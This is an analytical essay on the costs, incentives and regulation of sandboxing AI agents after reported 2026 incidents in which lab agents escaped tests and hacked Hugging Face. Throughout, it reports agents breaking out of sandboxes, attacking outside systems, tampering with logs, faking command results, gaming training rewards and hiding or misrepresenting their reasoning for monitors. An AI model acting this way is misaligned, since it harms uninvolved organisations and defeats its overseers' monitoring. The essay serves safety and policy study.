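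The 37% figure has since become a rule of thumb. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the university where both economists worked, presents it as a benchmark for executives' budgets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to agents. It says an organisation should spend no more than about a third of the harm it expects from agents on controls such as human review and automatic cut-offs, and it calls spending more "over-insuring". This limit is too strict, because the proof covers only two families of curves and depends on several assumptions that don't fit agents well.

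### Assumptions that agents may break

The first assumption is that protection comes in small increments with no fixed cost. But much of the cost of isolating agents is fixed, and doing half the work may achieve nothing. Suppose completely disconnecting a set of tests costs $4 million, and stopping halfway would leave one shared service online for the agents to find. If full disconnection prevents the whole $6 million of expected loss, the firm should spend the $4 million, which is 67% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs would raise their limit.

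The limit can fail even without fixed costs. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case that follows all the original rules but in which the best level of spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, it comes close to 100%. These cases are modelled on threats that enough spending removes completely, whereas in the two original families spending reduces the risk but never to zero. An air gap comes close to completely removing the threat of an agent attacking outsiders over the internet.

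The original model also includes only one threat, with a probability the firm can't change. An AI developer can raise or lower that probability. Better training makes an agent less likely to attack anything, while a sandbox that blocks a file the task needs can give the agent a reason to look for a way out. Agents' attacks also come in bursts, because one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the theory to cover this, which brings it closer to what happened at OpenAI.

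In Choi's model, the firm also chooses how widely to use AI, along with how much to spend on security. How widely it uses AI affects both the chance of a breach and the damage. More capable AI is more productive, but the firm also gives it more access, so a breach does more harm. Containment, such as narrow permissions and separated data, limits the damage.

In one example, the firm's readiness for AI and the severity of losses are both set at 2 on the model's arbitrary scale. Raising the AI's capability from 1 to 2 lowers the firm's best level of AI use from 1.17 to 1.00. If better containment then halves the severity of losses, the best level of use more than doubles, to 2.17. The basic test leaves out this benefit because it includes only prevented harm.

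The result depends on the assumption that more capable AI gets more access. Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, but accepts that such surveys don't directly show that access grows with capability. The assumption does fit Anthropic's experience, since the company now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier.

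Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a firm that cares only about its average loss. Such a firm is indifferent between losing $10,000 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A firm that would be bankrupted by losing $1 million should pay more than $10,000 to avoid that chance. The 37% limit therefore does not apply to the decision whether to build an SL5 data centre to protect model weights from hostile states.

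Finally, the model covers a single period. Maryland Smith Research replies that a firm can update the probabilities and losses as threats change, but this works only if the firm can measure them. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, an organisation can't tell what its controls are worth if it can't reconstruct what its agents did. Good logs are therefore worth paying for even when they don't prevent any losses.

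### Can isolation keep pace with better agents?

These calculations all treat *e* as fixed, but a sandbox that contains today's agent may not contain next year's. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that a developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives as OpenAI's agents had, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests.

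The argument's two premises are that agents will improve faster than the defences around them and that their motives will stay the same. The first is uncertain because defenders can use the agents too. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes, and engineers can then fix what the models find. But an agent can still escape if the defenders miss a single serious weakness.

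In 2026 a tester found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine did not contain a cyber-capable model. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduces this result with the words "It won't work", but the tester's own conclusion, quoted in a reader's comment under the post, was less bleak. The agent froze a machine running Firecracker, which has far less code to attack, but did not escape. It might have escaped with more time, so the tester also recommends limiting how long agents can run, giving each one a clean environment and as few privileges as possible, and monitoring what it does.

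Alderson, a software practitioner, thinks the sandboxes that failed did so because they were lax. OpenAI had assumed that agents couldn't write to the internet if a proxy blocked one type of request, and it had allowlisted a very broad Microsoft storage domain. If Alderson is right, the 2026 incidents are weak evidence of how well a carefully built sandbox would hold. This explanation is convincing where somebody had left a connection open, but less so for OpenAI's package mirror, where agents found previously unknown flaws, including new ones after the repair. Even there, a design without the mirror would have closed that route.

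Others conclude that isolation has to be stronger. Abdollahi and colleagues start from the same incidents, noting that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines and that some tampered with logs. They propose Airlock, the two-machine design that made whole tasks take only 7% longer. If it holds up, it would keep isolation ahead of agents' ability to escape for a while, with little slowdown.

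Layers of isolation also slow an attack, but this helps only if someone uses the extra time to stop it. If staff need two hours to notice and stop an attack, a one-hour delay prevents nothing, while a three-hour delay can prevent the whole loss. Anthropic's harmful runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was long enough for a live monitor to intervene. OpenAI had weeks between its agents' first outside access and the breach, but didn't use that time. Faster detection would have helped more in that case than a slightly better sandbox.

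Separating the parts of the test narrows the dispute. Suppose a sandbox prevents 99% of harmful runs and agents attempt harm at Anthropic's rate. If each case causes a $1 million loss, the sandbox prevents about $42 of loss per run and lets through 43 cents. Now suppose agents become ten times as likely to attempt something harmful, and so skilled that the sandbox stops only half of the cases. It then prevents $213 of loss per run and lets through another $213. This makes the sandbox five times as valuable as before, even though it lets through 500 times as much harm.

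Cotra warns about the harm that isolation fails to stop, and she is probably right about that. Her critics are right that isolation is still worth its cost, which she doesn't deny, since she objects to relying on it alone. Isolation would stop being worth its cost only if *e* fell close to zero, as it might for an agent that could get through any affordable barrier. The money would then be better spent elsewhere, much as Gordon and Loeb found for information too exposed to be worth protecting.

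### Isolation, monitoring or better behaviour?

A developer could instead spend the money on monitoring agents or training them to behave better. Training lowers *p*, while isolation keeps an agent that misbehaves away from other people's systems. Monitoring lets someone stop the run early or blocks the harmful action before it happens.

Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, which provides the best evidence for comparing them. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on one of its public models would have stopped all three main incidents, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. New monitors that read agents' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case but caught the others. Anthropic built or improved some of these monitors after the incidents, so they may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

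In Anthropic's simulated exercise, better training cut the share of harmful runs from 82% with Mythos 5 to about a third with its successors, equivalent to an *e* of about 0.6. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so nobody knows how well this result carries over to real systems. Anthropic's checks before release had also failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. By contrast, a tester can check a sandbox for an open connection in seconds.

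Getting training right is also expensive. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it had learned to game its rewards. In April, the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. To test the effects of such faults, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The company's production models did not do this to the same degree. Repairing tasks is therefore worth a lot, and unlike a sandbox, it is a one-time expense for each model, however many people use it.

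Each measure reduces the value of the others. If better training prevents 60% of harmful runs, the maximum value of isolation falls from $43 per run to $17. A developer should therefore start with the measure that prevents the most loss per dollar, then recalculate. For a hacking test, that measure is almost always closing the network, because the fixed cost is low and the usual filters would spoil the measurement. For an agent that needs the open web, monitoring may come first.

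A second safety measure adds less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Two independent measures that each stop 90% of harmful runs together let through 1%. If they always fail together, they let through 10%, and the second adds nothing. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning is likely to fail when the agent has deceived itself, as happened with Mythos 5. Blocking a connection doesn't depend on interpreting that reasoning, so it complements training better than such a monitor does. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

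Most organisations can't choose freely among the three, because only the developer can retrain a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, argues that much of the near-term risk from AI in cybersecurity comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can contain models on its own machines. A hospital that runs someone else's agent can limit what the agent can reach and log what it does. These are the only protections the hospital controls if the next version of the model behaves worse.

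## What makes an AI developer adopt isolation earlier or later?

In 2026, AI developers mostly tightened the isolation of their tests after an incident, even where the missing measure was cheap. Release schedules explain part of the delay, but inattention seems to explain at least as much. Customers push developers to isolate the products they buy, but outsiders who could be harmed by a test have little influence until something goes wrong. Regulators have begun to ask questions, but by early December the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

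### What a release date does to the cost

Removing OpenAI's package mirror before its hacking tests might have taken $45,000 worth of work, which ten engineers could have finished in about six working days. With a 5% chance of a breach and a 90% chance that removing the mirror prevents it, the work is worth doing only if a breach would cost more than $1 million. But if the model can't go on sale until the tests are over, the work also delays its release by six days. At a hypothetical $10 million of sales a day, the delay costs $60 million, which raises the threshold to about $1.3 billion.

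The real loss would be smaller, because customers can keep paying for an older model during the delay. But the delay appears in the schedule from the first day, and somebody has to justify it. If the isolation succeeds, no agents break out, and nobody can tell whether they would have without it.

Most of this cost disappears if the engineers prepare the packages months before the tests, because they then delay nothing and the developer pays only their wages. The same job looks about 1,300 times as expensive to a developer that starts it when the tests are due.

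### The race model

Delay looks even worse to a developer that fears a rival will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this fear, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

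In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/*n* on average. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

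*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 1, where differences in skill matter as much to the race as differences in precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
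| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the danger. So does knowing more about their own or their rivals' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public and enmity (*e*) is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Danger falls when capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a large µ), because a team then gains little from skimping on safety.

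The model fits isolation only partly. It has a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had anything to release. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A race could explain why a developer puts off eleven weeks of work on packages, but not why it skips a 10-second check for an open internet connection. Finally, the model leaves out customers, courts, regulators and the possibility that outsiders are harmed while the teams carry on.

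Later models fill some of these gaps. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper on the race for AI supremacy, adds repeated rounds and a chance that a company's unsafe work is discovered, in which case nobody uses its products. In an invented example, two companies compete in a market worth $100 million a round. Precautions cost $10 million, and a company that skips them works 1.5 times as fast and takes 60% of the market. If both companies take precautions, they split the market and earn $40 million each. If only one does, the other earns $60 million, or nothing if it is discovered. Skipping precautions against a careful rival therefore pays on average unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. Victims don't always notice unsafe work. In the Anthropic incidents, neither of the two victims that the company could reach had noticed anything.

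*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a race in which the risk falls on the company that takes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models and describes the rules. The race lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. Unsafe choices also add to the risk of a setback, in which the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize. If both companies always choose safely, each earns 59 points on average. A company that always chooses unsafely against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback. Mutual caution is therefore stable only if the risk of a setback is at least 51.5%.

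In that game, a company that cuts corners bears the whole loss from a setback. If outsiders bore half of that loss, the company would keep 60.8 of its 121.6 in earnings even when a setback was certain, which is more than it would earn by being careful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safer when teams know less about each other's progress. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a slower pace. The results need not conflict. A team that chooses its precautions once may take more care if it can't see a rival close behind, while two firms that have agreed to go slowly each need to see that the other is keeping to the agreement. Secrecy about test environments seems closer to the second case, because a developer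 can't tell whether its rivals are isolating their agents too.

### How much does the schedule explain?

The most direct evidence is a report that OpenAI's executives prioritised the speed of testing over employees' worries, though the report is more about monitoring than sandboxing.

Outside testers feel the same pressure. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, which limits how much they can test. A two-day check that the test environment is sealed would use a tenth of a four-week window but 40% of a five-day one. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, also said that testers have to stay on a company's good side because it gives them access voluntarily. A tester in that position may hesitate to ask for two more days. But the testers were describing how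 long they have to study models, and none is reported to have skipped a sandbox check for lack of time, so the effect of short deadlines on these checks is an inference.

Insiders blame competition more generally. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic has written that without global coordination, companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

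The UK's AISI is the best evidence that schedule pressure isn't the whole explanation. It has no product to release, yet it gave agents open internet access and had no live monitor on the test. Anthropic's case also looks more like a misunderstanding with Irregular than a decision to save time. Security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that agents going beyond a test environment was nothing new, but they were surprised that the AI companies lacked the controls to see it happen. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called constant checks of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". These reactions suggest inexperience as much as hurry, though they came after the event, when the missing controls were easy to name.

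Developers have also accepted delays after recognising a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic, however, said in August that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

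There is therefore good evidence that schedule pressure led to short tests and was one reason OpenAI kept its tests going. The evidence that it caused the holes in the sandboxes is much weaker.

### Rules that apply at release

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that says what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025 edition) found deployment safeguards in the policies of 12 companies and conditions for halting deployment plans in nine. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the current standard is still to assess a single model's risks at its public release.

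A developer that follows such rules needs its safeguards ready by the release date, but it may use the model internally for months before that, with fewer restrictions and wider access than any customer gets. Some models are never released, so the rules never require safeguards for them. Anthropic uses an unreleased model it calls Model 2 "heavily" for coding, work as an agent and generating data, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI also never planned to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

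Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concludes that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argues that a clever model with bad aims can do harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before release comes too late. The 2026 incidents support his argument, since agents at OpenAI first escaped during training and most of the models that attacked outsiders did so in tests. METR had made a similar case in January 2025.

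His conclusion is too strong for misuse. Criminals can't use a model that its developer hasn't released, so withholding release is still an important barrier. But he is right about the timing of isolation. A sandbox has to work before a model first uses tools in training, and a rule that applies only at release doesn't require developers to have one by then.

Some of the rules cover more than release. OpenAI's policy required a pause when Astra reached the critical level, and Google DeepMind and Meta have made commitments on monitoring and loss of control. But reviewers for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called attempts of this kind "entirely inadequate". The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also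 found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. A framework gives a company little reason to build isolation early if the company can loosen it when it becomes inconvenient.

METR would rather assess a whole company at regular intervals, including the models it uses internally. That would relieve some of the pressure in the weeks before a release. A developer could still fix the worst problems just before each assessment, but it couldn't avoid one by keeping a model private.

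### Commercial reasons to isolate

Isolation can also increase a vendor's revenue, because users can leave a sandboxed agent to work without approving each step. If this lets a customer complete 25 tasks a day instead of 15, the vendor earns an extra $2,500 a year from that customer, at $1 a task and 250 working days. These task counts are invented, but an increase would be consistent with Anthropic's and Cursor's reports that their sandboxes reduced interruptions.

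There is less evidence that customers demand isolation. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built central controls over their agents' sandboxes, presumably because companies were interested in them. Yet some of Anthropic's business customers complained when a virtual machine hid an agent from their security software, because they wanted control over the agent and the stronger sandbox gave them less.

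Customers also care mainly about the product they use. OpenAI sold Codex without internet access more than a year before it similarly limited its own research sandboxes. Research needs more software than a typical customer's project, which explains some of the delay. But a customer can see whether Codex has internet access and buy another product, while Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's tests or opt out of them.

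An incident gives the developer a stronger reason to care about people outside the company. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours investigating the breach, worth between $4 million and $15 million. The most likely figure, about $7 million, is more than 150 times the estimated cost of preparing the packages in advance. Some of this may not be extra spending, since OpenAI could have taken the computing time from its existing research budget. One of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

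OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the breach to affect the opening price. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. These aims conflict when a safety measure slows growth, but a break-in at another company hurts both aims.

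An incident damages trust only if people hear about it, so a company worried about trust has reason to keep quiet about incidents as well as prevent them. Legal caution also discourages disclosure. ZURB reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. One lawyer's explanation was that a very specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it. A vague plan is safer in court, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the company is ready.

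### When employees doubt that a model can be released

The gap between internal and public models may be widening. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

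An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

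The sources are unnamed, and two dozen people are too few to show how common the view is in companies of this size. Their account still matters because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Without a release date, a developer would have one less reason to hurry. But it would also have no customers asking for a sandbox and no rules to meet at release, and its own researchers would want to give the model as much access as possible.

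Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. If so, monitors that read reasoning will catch less, and isolation becomes more valuable. Anthropic's training delay is more persuasive than either company's general assurances, because Anthropic accepted the delay before the model existed.

### Who pays when outsiders are harmed?

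After the breach, Hugging Face had to investigate more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker, so the company ran an open Chinese model on its own servers. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, along with the records of what the agents had done.

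The law gives little guidance on whether developers must pay for damage their agents cause. Forlini notes that breaking into another company's systems is a serious crime when a person does it, but that it's unclear whether the law treats an agent as an extension of its developer. By October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) listed a Hugging Face lawsuit among the consequences. If a court made developers pay for what their agents do in tests, they would have more reason to isolate early. A settlement would have less effect on other developers, especially if its terms stayed secret.

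In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, compares the escapes to industrial accidents. He argues that governments regulate chemical plants because a leak can drift over a town whose people never signed a contract with the plant. When a cloud service fails, the customers who suffer are ones who chose it. Even the faulty CrowdStrike update that stopped about 8.5 million computers directly hit only machines whose owners had installed the product. Hugging Face, like the townspeople, had not agreed to anything. Mogull expects the industry will either control itself or face blunt government rules.

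He thinks these may be the first computing accidents to directly harm an organisation with no relationship to the one that caused them. The Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread across the early internet much faster than intended, may be an earlier example. It led the US government to fund a permanent centre for responding to such incidents. The comparison with chemical accidents is too generous to AI developers in one respect, because people usually notice a toxic cloud but an organisation may never learn that somebody's agent has read its database.

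*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents, then look for patterns. A near-miss report about the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 would have let other developers check their own shared services two months earlier, but nothing obliged OpenAI to tell them.

### Duties to report

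California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that these laws may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The three laws define such an incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth applies only if all of these are true:

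- the model deceived its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour
- it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and didn't set out to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small by the laws' standards. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR has since found that some agents faked the results of their commands, which strengthens the case on the first condition but not the third.

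A developer can't be sure an incident meets such conditions until it has investigated, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Even when developers must report, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and would extend the laws to models that are not public. They also warn that a company can avoid reporting by doing a poor risk assessment if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

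One effect of a broader duty to report incidents would be to discourage isolation, because a developer that watches its sandboxes closely will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that careful developers don't look worse.

### Investigations in Europe and the United States

The European Commission's AI Office is the most powerful body to have taken up the cases, and it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against these developers since August 2026. It found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to leading developers cover, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

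The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises accounts from people who said the Commission was preparing to open proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

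The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Lawyers have pointed out that both sets of incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

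The exemption's wording covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That describes OpenAI's research model, on which most of the attacking agents ran, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. The Commission's case therefore looks stronger for models already on sale. If the exemption holds for unreleased models, the Act will have the same gap as the companies' own frameworks, and a developer could run its most dangerous model indefinitely before release without being subject to the Act's rules on risk.

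US inquiries have so far mostly sought information. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions to answer by 1 October, ahead of a planned Senate subcommittee inquiry (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the letter). METR's president gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September.

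The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, asks for less. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to arrange outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory can avoid testing by saying that it hasn't yet been appropriate. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta, whose models had also attacked outsiders, did not.

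### METR's call for independent investigations

In May METR published a report documenting 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 28 July it proposed that developers log every serious case and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst. METR said these investigations should find out why the agents misbehaved, whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

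Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. METR accepts that an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The developer would have to supply staff time and computing power, and trust outsiders with some of its most valuable secrets.

The six-day review at OpenAI fell well short of this, partly because the reviewers couldn't run the main model. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that METR took no payment for the work, which removes one possible conflict of interest. But OpenAI decided what the reviewers could examine. Fortune (2026) quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who compares the situation to an air crash and says the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the investigation in this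 way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what METR asked for, but both arrangements are voluntary. A developer with more to hide could refuse and would then face less criticism of its sandboxes than one that agreed.

### Do incidents bring lasting change?

Research on ordinary data breaches gives some reason for doubt. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that only 49% of organisations that had suffered a breach planned to invest in security afterwards, down from 63% a year earlier. Some of that planned investment may never happen.

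*Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure with those that invested after one. Early investments were associated with fewer later failures and had a larger effect than reactive ones, though the benefit of early investment was smaller when outside pressure prompted it. The organisations weren't assigned to invest early or late, so better management may explain part of the difference. But reactive investments can fall short, as OpenAI's first repair in July did when it held for about a day at most once the tests resumed.

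AI developers have responded to their incidents more strongly than most of the organisations in IBM's survey, but those organisations were usually the victims of a data breach, whereas the AI developers' agents were the attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations, but only while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). The more lasting measures have reached different stages.

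| Measure | Latest known stage | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no internet access for high-risk jobs | Installed, according to OpenAI | METR's August review left out OpenAI's repairs |
| OpenAI: monitoring of internal agents | Installed, according to OpenAI | Two outsiders found new weaknesses in October |
| OpenAI: tests end automatically if nobody answers an alert | Announced | Nothing to check yet |
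| Anthropic: live blocking during hacking tests | Installed, according to Anthropic | METR is to investigate the incidents that led to it |
| Anthropic: sandbox connects only to the model in outside tests | Rule in force | The evaluator checks its own sandbox |
| AISI: live monitoring of tests | In progress | Unknown |
| Paris Call: outside testing and shared alerts | Announced | No deadline |

The October result is the most informative. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had also spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several there. A tester with three weeks and inside access should find something, so neither result means the systems are useless. But OpenAI's own engineers had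 missed the weaknesses, which were found three months after the breach, when the company had more reason than ever to get its monitoring right.

Outsiders have scrutinised the network restrictions less than the monitors, although the restrictions would do more to protect strangers. The restrictions are also easier to undo, because an engineer who needs one more package for an urgent test can add an exception in minutes. If nobody removes the exception, the sandbox keeps its outside connection.
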